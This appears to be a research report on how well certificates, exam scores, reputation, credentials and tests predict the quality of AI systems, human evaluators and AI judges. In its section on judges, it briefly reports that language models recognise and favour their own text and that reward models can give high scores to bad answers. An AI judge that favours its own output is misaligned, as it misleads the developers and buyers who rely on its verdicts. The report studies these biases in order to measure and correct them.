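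The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. It covers an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, risk assessments, assignment of responsibilities and procedures for improving them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes certification as voluntary and typically valid for three years, with annual audits in between.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the certificate is evidence of a documented, audited process for finding and treating AI risks, not evidence that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The certificate also does not measure what a system can do, so two vendors could both hold it even if one's model made three times as many mistakes as the other's.

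*CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes adding a separate technical diagnosis to each audit finding for AI systems that control physical equipment, and applies the method retrospectively to an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. This is a reasonable way to address what the standard leaves out. Another is to examine the system directly, for example with the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a structured questionnaire that *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes. Its six topics include reliability, fairness and security.

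ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) says that it adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, and that accreditation bodies can use the new standard to assess certifiers. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes certification to ISO/IEC 42001 as a new market that needs its own criteria for auditors' competence.

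TRUSTe's history suggests that supervising certifiers is worthwhile. A buyer should ask whether the certifier is accredited for this specific standard, because a firm can be competent to audit factories and know little about AI. Accreditation makes the audit more reliable, but even a competent audit of a management system doesn't measure how well a model summarises patient records.

No published study appears to link ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to the performance of AI systems, so the certificate's predictive validity is unknown and could even be negative. Careful companies may be more likely both to seek the certificate and to build better systems. But companies with weak products may want it most, and audits may fail too few of them. Edelman's data suggests that the first holders of a seal can be a poor guide to later ones, so a favourable early result might not hold for long.

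The certificate can still be useful when the buyer cares how the vendor is managed. A hospital, for example, may need a vendor that records incidents, tells customers about changes and has someone responsible for fixing faults. A buyer with such needs should check which products and offices the certificate covers and ask for the latest audit findings.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

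The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires a conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk, to check that they meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who performs the assessment, but it doesn't yet include the amendments made in 2026.

For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit decisions and education, the vendor checks its own system. For biometric systems, it may do so only if it has fully applied the relevant European standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to carry out assessments. Medical devices, lifts and other products with their own safety laws follow the procedures in those laws, which often involve a notified body.

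The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because the standards and national authorities were late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in November 2026. As *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't automatically mean compliance with the Act.

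Even when the rules apply, they will help buyers little in choosing between systems. Every vendor of a new high-risk system will have to complete an assessment, so weak vendors can't gain an advantage by volunteering for one, but buyers can't use a pass to choose between systems that have all passed. A missing assessment may not help them choose either, because many systems on the market before the deadline can stay there without one until their design changes significantly.

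The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the vendor planned and documented the change in advance. This rule suits AI better than a fixed expiry date, because a vendor can replace the underlying model the day after an audit.

### Certificates for AI agents

Frequent changes are a particular problem for agents because their performance depends on their instructions and tools as well as the model, as it did for Llama 4 Maverick on the maintenance tasks. A useful certificate for an agent would name the model version, tools and permissions that the certifier tested, and lapse when any of them changed.

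The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, combines certification under its own standard for agents, AIUC-1, with insurance for losses that agents cause. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to turn away bad risks. TRUSTe had no such reason, and its terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications. Still, an insurer has an incentive to predict only the losses it covers, and an agent that writes mediocre summaries may never cause a claim. For agents too, there seems to be no published study of whether certified systems do better work than uncertified ones.

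### Professional exams taken by AI

Developers often report that a model has passed an exam for doctors or lawyers. A model's pass may not mean the same thing as a pass by a person who goes on to qualify, though readers may be inclined to treat both as certificates.

The best-known example is GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which is used to license lawyers in much of the United States. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400, which it put at around the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez re-examined that percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) and found that it was close to what a comparison with February candidates in Illinois would give. Many February candidates have already failed the exam in July, so as a group they score lower than candidates in general. Martínez also estimated how GPT-4's score compared with those of other groups.

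| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

A law firm deciding whether GPT-4 could do a lawyer's work would have needed the last row, because people who failed the exam can't practise. Martínez also questioned how the essays were marked. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same mistake is possible with any exam that reports percentiles. The mistake wouldn't have changed which of two models ranked higher.

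An exam can be valid for people but much less valid for models. Suppose that good work depends equally on knowledge and judgement, and that an exam measures knowledge perfectly but judgement not at all. People develop both through the same years of study and practice. If the two correlate at 0.6 and vary equally, the exam's correlation with good work is 0.89, which is excellent even though the exam doesn't measure judgement.

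Now suppose that every model in a group has learned the textbooks, so their knowledge varies only a fifth as much as their judgement, and that the two are unrelated. The same exam then correlates with good work at only 0.20. The exam worked for people because their knowledge was a sign of their judgement, and a validity figure from human candidates doesn't show whether that link exists in models.

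Professional exams don't need to test some abilities, because people who lack them seldom get far enough to sit the exam. A law graduate, for instance, can usually remember yesterday's meeting, follow formatting instructions and notice when a client has left something out. A model may lack any of these abilities and still pass. GLM-5.1 scored well on Japan's medical licensing exam but often left out the answer box that a mathematics test required.

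A model may have seen the exam questions in training. Its score also applies only to the version and settings tested, whereas a licence stays with the person who earned it. A regulator can revoke a lawyer's licence for bad conduct after the exam, but an exam score gives nobody that power over a model.

A professional exam is still useful for ruling out weak models. A model that can't answer questions about drug interactions, with the same tools it would have on the ward, is a poor candidate for advising on prescriptions. But the exam is little help in choosing among models that all pass comfortably, as Hokkaido's three candidates did.

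### Vendor reputation

A good reputation can be more informative than a certificate if it is based on many customers' experience. The eBay badge made less difference for sellers with long records, presumably because buyers already had evidence of how those sellers behaved.

For AI systems, that evidence goes out of date quickly. A vendor may have earned its reputation with a model it no longer sells, or with a chatbot when the buyer needs an agent. Edelman's account of slow learners applies here too. If customers take a year to notice a decline in quality, the vendor keeps its old reputation for that year, and a new vendor with a better system goes unnoticed for about as long. No study in this area seems to have measured how well a vendor's reputation predicts the performance of its next model.

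Many eBay sellers had similarly high average ratings, and these averages correlated only weakly (0.12 to 0.15) with the badge, which depended partly on how often customers had a very bad experience. A buyer of AI systems who asks other customers whether they are satisfied will probably hear much the same about every established vendor. It is more useful to ask how often the system failed badly, what the vendor did about it, and whether the customer still uses the same version.

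Former customers are worth asking too, because a vendor is unlikely to offer them as references. The buyer should also find out how difficult the vendor's work for them was. Elfenbein and colleagues cite research suggesting that hospitals in New York turned away severely ill patients to protect their public grades. An AI vendor could similarly protect its record by declining clients with difficult work.

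## Choosing human evaluators

Human evaluators grade an AI system's answers, pick the better of two outputs, or write the reference answers that other people use for marking. The criterion for choosing graders is how often their verdicts are right, while for people comparing outputs it may be how often they pick the one the system's users would prefer.

Employers usually choose evaluators by their degrees, years of experience, standing among colleagues and, on work platforms, the share of their past work that clients approved. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) separates credentials, which workers bring from outside, from the record they build on a platform. Most research on how well these signals predict good judgement is about scientists, journal reviewers and forecasters, so it is only indirect evidence about people who grade AI.

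### Standing among experts

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether the experts whom colleagues rate highly are also the most accurate. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. Participants briefly described their experience to one another. They then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well each group member, including themselves, would do on factual questions about their field. An expert's standing was the average rating from the others.

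Each group then answered five to ten questions whose answers the organisers knew, for example from unpublished experiments. The experts answered privately, saw everyone's estimates, usually discussed them, and then answered privately again.

The experts largely agreed about who would do well. Self-ratings and ratings by others correlated at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most people were strangers who had heard one another speak for about a minute. But standing was only weakly related to accuracy. The table gives the correlation between standing and error, so a negative figure means the more highly regarded experts were closer to the truth.

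| Workshop | Experts | Questions | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

After discussion, the six correlations average about −0.21, a predictive validity of 0.21. At that level, the more highly regarded of two experts is more accurate about 57% of the time. Standing predicted accuracy only weakly here, but there is no sign that more highly regarded experts were less accurate.

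None of the correlations was statistically significant, but the groups were small. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and the one from the risk analysis workshop fell just short. Five to ten questions also measure a person's accuracy poorly. If half the variation in the experts' results was luck, standing would correlate at about 0.3 with their real accuracy.

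Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find accurate experts is to test them. They note that every group had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate. But in a group of 20 answering six questions, somebody will probably look consistent by luck, so a useful test needs more questions than theirs had.

For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked academics and non-experts to forecast how people would perform on a task under 15 incentives and other conditions. The academics' rank, citations, field and experience with similar experiments did not correlate with their accuracy.

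People with more expertise did make smaller errors. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2016) lists the average error as 169 for professors, 171 for doctoral students, 187 for undergraduates and 271 for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Random guesses would have been off by about 416. But the academics were no better than the non-experts at ranking the 15 conditions. People hired to choose the better of two AI answers need to rank well, and experts' advantage in estimating quantities may not carry over to that task.

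### Hiring reviewers on their record or on a trial

Journal reviewers' work is closer to grading AI output, because they read a long technical text and report what is wrong with it. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 reviewers for a leading emergency medicine journal and compared their backgrounds with the scores from 1 to 5 that editors had given 2,856 of their reviews.

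Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and leadership of a funded research project didn't predict good reviews. With other traits held equal, the odds of an acceptable review were 1.85 times as high for reviewers at university-run hospitals as for those elsewhere, and 1.89 times as high for people who had formally assessed grant applications. Members of editorial boards had 1.79 times the odds of writing an excellent review instead of a satisfactory one. In comparisons that didn't adjust for other traits, reviewers who had finished their training within the past ten years also did better, and those who sat on research ethics boards did worse.

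These traits were of little help in practice, despite odds ratios near 2. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, a model using all the traits would pick the acceptable one about 52% of the time. Given one excellent and one satisfactory review, it would pick the excellent one 53% of the time.

Range restriction may partly explain why the reviewers' traits didn't predict review quality better. The journal stops using reviewers who regularly do unsatisfactory work, and only 189 of the 2,856 reviews were unsatisfactory. The same traits might predict more among new applicants. The study also measured quality by an editor's opinion of the review, which isn't quite the same as whether the reviewer found the paper's errors.

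Callaham and Tercier found only four earlier studies of what makes a good reviewer, and these generally also found that younger reviewers and those at universities wrote better reviews. In a study at the *BMJ*, youth and training in epidemiology or statistics together explained just 2% of the variation in review quality, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14. Only a study by Evans found a large effect. Reviewers who were under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who had written the paper had an 87% chance of producing a good review, against 7% for reviewers with none of these characteristics. However, only 4% of reviewers had all four, and the reviews were scored by just three editors, who may have been more generous to people they knew.

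*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes choosing reviewers by a trial review instead of looking for better credentials. The researchers invited master's and junior doctoral students, mainly from five leading American universities, to review one unpublished machine-learning paper each. Of the 134 who submitted a review, they chose 52 to serve at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They based their choice on their own reading of the reviews, an outside expert's reading for two of the papers, and the opinions of the papers' authors where available.

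Senior reviewers at the conference scored each review from 1 to 3 without knowing which group the reviewer belonged to. The novices averaged 2.26, and the regular reviewers averaged 2.08. Reviewers whom the organisers had invited for their experience, past performance or recommendations averaged 2.11. The novices had rated their own expertise slightly lower than the regular reviewers had.

About 12% of the chosen novices met the conference's usual requirements for volunteers (two papers at top conferences and experience of reviewing for one), compared with about 13% of everyone who completed the trial. If the requirements were a good signal of reviewing ability, the share should have been higher among those chosen, especially as the judges couldn't see the candidates' records. Applying the requirements first would have excluded nearly nine in ten of the chosen novices.

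The trial may not fully explain the novices' better scores. The novices had about three papers each, while regular reviewers had more than five, and the novices' papers matched their interests better. They also had a senior researcher to consult, extra reminders and feedback on common faults in their first drafts. The unsuccessful candidates did not review for the conference, so there is no direct measure of how much better the successful ones were.

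Some evidence counts against mentoring as the main explanation. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, randomly assigned new reviewers at the emergency medicine journal to receive either standard materials alone or the same materials plus a mentor, who was one of the journal's best reviewers. The 24 with mentors averaged 3.5 out of 5 for review quality, and the 22 without averaged 3.4. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and its mentors gave looser help than the novices at ICML received.

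### Fame and forecasting

Political forecasting offers the clearest candidate for a true reversal, in which better-known experts are less accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from hundreds of experts over about two decades and checked them against events. Doctorates, policy experience, access to classified information and years in the field made almost no difference to accuracy, according to a passage from his book quoted by Marquette University Law School. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that the one consistent difference he found was that more famous experts made worse predictions.

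Tetlock, in *the problem with punditry*, attributes this to how experts think. He calls those who apply one grand theory to everything "hedgehogs", and those who draw on many ideas and qualify their claims "foxes". Hedgehogs get more media attention because their stories are simpler and more confident, but they make more mistakes. Experts who tended to make optimistic ten-year forecasts gave their optimistic scenarios a 65% chance, but only 15% came true. Pessimists gave their bleak scenarios a 70% chance, and 12% came true.

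Fame can therefore be worse than useless for choosing a forecaster, but the finding probably doesn't extend to every kind of fame. Political forecasters often wait years to learn whether they were right, and audiences rarely track their accuracy. A surgeon's or programmer's reputation may be more informative if it comes from results that others can check. But a company choosing someone to predict what AI systems will do should give no credit for television appearances, and should be wary of confidence without a record of accurate forecasts.

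### Approval rates and tests on the task

On Mechanical Turk, a worker's approval rate is the percentage of their submitted tasks that clients accepted. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, recruited workers at three minimum approval rates. They gave the workers short texts, such as a question with its correct answer, and asked them to mark the words that supported the answer. They warned in the instructions that they would reject work with no words marked.

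Workers with approval rates above 80% left about 17% of their responses empty on one set of questions. When the minimum rate was 95%, about 1.7% were empty. The 80% threshold also admits workers with high rates, so the gap between low-rated and high-rated workers may be even larger.

Many of the non-empty responses were also poor. At every approval level, Chiang and Lee found people who marked only the first word, chose words at random or missed obviously important ones. Some workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification, which Amazon awards for consistent success across many clients, also repeatedly did poor work. Chiang and Lee judged quality by reading the responses and didn't count how many were bad, so their experiment doesn't show how much poor work a 95% threshold lets through.

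A high approval rate shows that clients accepted the work, and many clients may not check it closely. Filtering by approval rate is an easy way to exclude people who make no effort, but it is much less useful for identifying people who can do a difficult task.

To build *QuALITY*, a test of reading comprehension with long passages, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) considered only Mechanical Turk workers with more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. They then gave candidates a passage of about 3,000 words with ten multiple-choice questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass, a worker had to get no more than one of the clear questions wrong, spot at least one of the ambiguous ones, and recognise at least half of the clear ones as clear.

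Of the 148 workers who took the test, 45 passed. An employer who relied on the approval rate alone would have hired all 148. Pang and colleagues paid each worker $5 for taking the test and another $5 for passing, or about $21 for each worker who passed, and they also spent time writing and running the test. They didn't hire the workers who failed, so nobody knows how well those workers would have done. The 45 who passed did well afterwards. Their choices matched the final answer 91.2% of the time, although their own votes helped determine that answer.

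Pang and colleagues hired the people who wrote the questions in a similar way. From 169 applicants they selected 37 for a paid trial of about two hours, read the results and hired 22. They later dropped two of these for weak questions and two for missing deadlines. Even a trial on the real task doesn't remove the need to watch what people do once they start.

### Building a panel

A sensible procedure first screens out only people who can't do the work at all, such as those who don't read the language well or know nothing of the subject, and then uses a test to choose among the rest. Requiring a long publication list or a senior title at the screening stage may exclude many of the best candidates, as ICML's filter would have done.

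The test should use the kind of material the evaluator will grade, with answers the employer already knows. A hospital hiring people to grade medical answers could take 50 real answers from AI systems, have specialists identify the wrong ones, and see how many each candidate finds. The wrong answers should be plausible, since most people can spot obvious errors. It also helps to include a few questions with no clear answer, as Pang and colleagues did.

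Short tests make many mistakes. Suppose that good candidates judge 90% of answers correctly and weak ones 70%.

| Length of test | Pass mark | Good candidates who pass | Weak candidates who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 9 | 74% | 15% |
| 20 questions | 17 | 87% | 11% |
| 50 questions | 41 | 98% | 4% |

With ten questions, the employer turns away a quarter of the good candidates. If applicants are scarce, 50 questions may well be worth the extra pay.

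Once people start, the employer should mix questions with known answers into their ordinary work. Pang and colleagues removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 75% in a round. A rule like this needs enough questions per round to be fair. Someone who is right 85% of the time has about a 7% chance of scoring below 75% on 20 questions. Over six such rounds, about one in three of these evaluators would fail at least once. It is better to use a running total, or to treat a bad round as a reason to look more closely.

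Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend much the same practices, including qualification tests, pilot studies and control questions. They examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found that few mentioned training or pilot studies. They judged the quality management in 30% of the work to be below standard. They also note that few researchers have measured how much each practice improves the result, so the case for the full procedure rests partly on common sense.

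### Pooling and weighting judgements

Several evaluators are usually better than one. If three people each judge 80% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A majority of nine people who are each right only 70% of the time does about as well, if their mistakes are also independent.

Averaging several people's judgments reduces error, but by less than it would if they didn't share some of their mistakes. In the forecasting errors that Slate Star Codex lists, single academics had an average error of 169, the average of five had an error of 114, and the average of twenty had an error of 99, so most of the benefit came from the first few people. If their errors had been independent, with no shared bias, the error would have fallen to about 76 with five people and about 38 with twenty. The average of five undergraduates had an error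 of 115, about the same as five academics and far lower than a single academic.

Burgman and colleagues similarly found that the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as its most highly regarded member had been beforehand, or more so, except in one workshop, where that person did slightly better. Accuracy improved after discussion in every workshop. Each expert answered alone before the discussion, which kept the most forceful person from setting everyone's starting point.

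An employer who has measured each evaluator's accuracy can also give better evaluators more weight. For right-or-wrong verdicts there is a simple rule. If mistakes are independent, and right and wrong answers are equally common and equally easy to judge, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is

weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The log-odds weight, ln(p/(1 − p)), is 2.20 for an evaluator who is right 90% of the time and 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time. The better evaluator should therefore outvote two weaker evaluators who disagree, but not three.

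The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method for estimating quantities, such as how often a system will fail, that rewards experts for knowing how uncertain they are. Experts answer each test question with three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. Over 20 questions, about one true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest number, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest.

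The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from this pattern by at least as much as the real expert did. Suppose one expert's true values fall 1, 8, 10 and 1 across the four ranges, and another's fall 4, 6, 6 and 4. The first expert scores 0.97. The second, whose ranges were too narrow, scores about 0.006. Cooke weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, and can give no weight to experts below a chosen calibration score. Even if the second expert's ranges were twice as informative, the first would have about 80 times the weight.

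The method is good at excluding people who are badly overconfident, but less good at ranking the rest. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so two equally good experts can get very different weights. Weighted votes call for the same caution. If two people get 18 and 16 answers right on a 20-question test, the difference could easily be luck, and the employer may as well give them equal votes. Klie and colleagues found that most projects settle disagreements by simple majority, which is reasonable when there is too little data to estimate each person's accuracy.

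### When nobody knows the right answers

An employer without an answer key can often make a small one. Burgman and colleagues suggest drawing test questions from unpublished data, earlier case studies and records from other places. A law firm could use old matters whose outcome the candidates don't know. It could also plant errors in sound documents and see which candidates find them.

Where that isn't possible, many projects fall back on agreement between evaluators. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn that people can agree because they have all misread the instructions in the same way. Agreement does contain information about accuracy, though, if the evaluators make their mistakes independently. Suppose three evaluators give right-or-wrong verdicts, each is right more often than not, and each is equally accurate on good and bad answers. For each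 pair, let

c = 2 × share of verdicts on which they agree − 1

Then the accuracy of evaluator A is

½ + ½ × √(c for A and B × c for A and C ÷ c for B and C)

If A and B agree on 74% of verdicts, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the three values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. These give accuracies of 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C, without anyone needing to know the correct answers. But if B and C had attended the same bad training course, their shared mistakes would cause the calculation to overestimate their accuracy and underestimate A's.

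Another check is to give evaluators the same item again some weeks later. If their two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, though consistent answers may also be wrong. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found only 56 reporting such a check.

Evaluators may disagree a lot for reasons other than their own mistakes. Harvey and colleagues distinguish these mistakes from vague instructions, items that lack the necessary information, and questions that depend on personal values. Replacing the evaluators helps only with mistakes, so managers should reread the instructions before dismissing anyone. Harvey and colleagues also cite research showing that managers often treat all disagreement as error and refuse to pay, which doesn't make vague instructions any clearer.

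Some tasks have no right answer. If a company wants to know which of two replies its customers prefer, it needs evaluators who resemble its customers, and a doctorate doesn't make someone more qualified. The evaluators also need to give their own opinions, because the company is paying for human preferences, regardless of how well AI judges can stand in for people. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers in late 2025, and some were struggling to stop paid workers from handing the task to a language model.

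### Where expertise is indispensable

The weak results for rank and reputation mostly come from comparisons among people who already had relevant training, so they don't show that untrained people can do the same work. Burgman and colleagues note that experts' estimates in their own field are generally better than lay people's, and that judgement has improved with experience in fields such as weather forecasting, where feedback is quick and clear. In the forecasting experiment, professors also had much smaller errors than online workers.

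That experiment was also a weak test of expertise. As Slate Star Codex points out, the academics had no established theory for predicting how the incentives would work, so they had to rely on intuition. A pharmacist who checks a drug dose has relevant knowledge to apply. An evaluator without such knowledge may be unable to tell a fluent wrong answer from a right one, and pooling the judgments of ten such evaluators won't help if they all believe the same wrong answer.

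The researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed regarded experts as the gold standard for annotation, but often couldn't afford to use them regularly. Their view is an opinion, not a measurement of accuracy. Even well-qualified experts can be inconsistent. In METR's study, for example, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes their projects had already merged. An employer who pays for only one expert's verdict on each answer should expect a lot of noise in the results.

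When experts are scarce, their time is probably best spent on work nobody else can do, such as writing the answer key, deciding which errors matter and settling cases on which other evaluators disagree. Tetlock similarly said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions and sketching options, though not at forecasting. A hospital might have two specialists establish the correct verdicts for 50 answers, then use those answers to test nurses, junior doctors and medical students. Those who pass could grade the ordinary answers, while the specialists grade those on which a mistake could harm a patient.

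## Choosing AI judges and reward models

An AI evaluator can grade far more answers than a panel of people, at much lower cost. Developers use AI evaluators to rank whole systems, to pick the best of several answers to one question, and to supply the reward when they train a model. Each use depends on a different ability, so an evaluator that suits one may be a poor choice for another.

### What each use requires

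Ranking systems with an AI judge involves averaging its verdicts over many questions, so random mistakes largely cancel. Suppose system X gives the better answer to 60% of questions, system Y gives the better answer to the other 40%, and the judge picks the better of two answers 70% of the time. The judge will prefer X on 54% of questions (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). With 100 questions, it ranks X first about 79% of the time, and with 1,000 questions, about 99%.

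Asking more questions doesn't average out a judge's bias. Suppose a second judge favours long answers, and Y's answers are longer. This judge is right on 60% of the questions where X did better and on 80% of those where Y did. Its overall accuracy is 68%, nearly the same as the first judge's, but it prefers X on only 44% of questions. With more questions, it becomes more likely to rank Y first, even though X is better.

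In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to one question and the judge picks one for the user. A good pick on one question doesn't help a user who got a bad pick on another. The judge also has to notice small differences, because answers from the same model are often much alike.

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model needs to rank the answers correctly, but the gaps between its scores matter too. It also has to handle answers that change as the language model learns, including bad ones that happen to score well.

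### Telling questions apart and telling answers apart

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across all questions and answers. This correlation can be high even if the judge can't pick the better of two answers to the same question. In this invented example, two judges score three answers to each of three questions.

| Question | True quality of the three answers | Judge A's scores | Judge B's scores |
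|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8, 7 | 8, 8, 8 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Medium | 6, 5, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Hard | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |

Judge A's scores correlate with true quality at 0.95 because it gives higher scores to answers to easy questions, which are usually better. But it gives all three answers to a question the same score, so choosing by its scores is the same as choosing at random. Judge B's correlation is only 0.32, yet it gives the best answer to each question the highest score. A third judge could rank the answers to every question from worst to best and still have an overall correlation of 0.80.

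Judge A couldn't rank systems either if they had all answered the same questions. Knowing which questions are hard helps only when systems have answered different ones, and giving them all the same test would be fairer.

### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, March 2026) measured this problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100. The reference scores, which came with the dataset, are themselves a proxy for quality, so the study measures how well GPT-5 reproduced those scores.

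The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) ÷ (average quality of the best answers − average quality of random picks)

Recovery is 100% for a judge that always finds the best answer and 0% for one that does no better than chance. In the invented example, it is 0% for Judge A and 100% for Judge B.

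GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but its recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. The correlation was 0.27 when each answer was compared only with others to the same prompt.

The overall figure was higher because most of the variation in scores was between prompts, 74% of it for the judge and 81% for the reference. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of two parts:

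overall r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r between prompts + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r within prompts

The second part contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. If GPT-5's scores had carried no information about which answer in a set was better, its overall correlation would still have been about 0.41. If it had ordered every set perfectly, the correlation would have been about 0.63, a difference of only 0.22 between useless and perfect selection.

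In a smaller test, the four answers to each prompt came from one model, which is how developers usually apply best-of-n. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2.2%. With only 24 prompts, the margin of error on recovery would be around 30 percentage points if results varied between prompts as much as in the main study, so the judge may have been moderately useful or worse than chance. The test does show that a judge can have a correlation of 0.70 and still produce almost no measured gain.

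Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall r | r within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation (r) in every row. The formula for selection gain predicts this, because gain is proportional to r and perfect selection has an r of 1. A buyer can use the within-prompt correlation as a rough forecast of recovery.

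Overall correlation ranks these five judges in the same order as recovery does, so a buyer who relied on it would have picked the right judge but expected too much from it. Comparing figures from different tests is riskier, because they depend heavily on the mix of questions and answers. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at separating the four original answers. The wider range of answer quality raised both figures, which is the reverse of range restriction. A developer can therefore make a judge look much better by testing it on answers that are easy to tell apart.

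### Ties

Much of the loss came from ties. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time, compared with 16% for the reference scores.

One remedy is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better. On 7,000 pairs, this cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, though the set included 500 very easy pairs, which make both methods look better. The result is more informative for the pairs that GPT-5 had tied when scoring each answer separately, although their reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and 78.5% of its choices were right, so it could evidently detect differences that its separate scores didn't show.

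As the number of answers grows, comparing every pair takes many more judgments than scoring each answer separately. Four answers need four scores or six comparisons, while sixteen need 16 scores or 120 comparisons. When Landesberg gave judges a fixed budget for choosing among four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

A cheaper remedy is to average the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of deserving 8 and a 40% chance of 9, and gives another a 60% chance of 8 and a 40% chance of 7. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the average consistently did better than the most likely score. This works only if the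 vendor lets the buyer see the probabilities.

### Biases

AI judges can favour an answer for its position, length or style. Some also favour their own work. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that language models recognise and favour text they generated themselves. A company that uses one vendor's model to judge that vendor's systems against others should check for this bias first.

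Position bias is easy to measure, because the tester only has to swap the answers. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements, and showed each pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same position both times in 58 pairs, so its verdicts depended almost entirely on the order. Qwen2.5-32B did so in five pairs. These are small models, and leading models may not have the same fault, but checking for it only doubles the number of calls.

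Repeating a question with the answers in the same order won't reveal position bias, since a judge that always picks the first answer will pick it every time. Repetition can reveal random variation, which *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured across several kinds of writing task.

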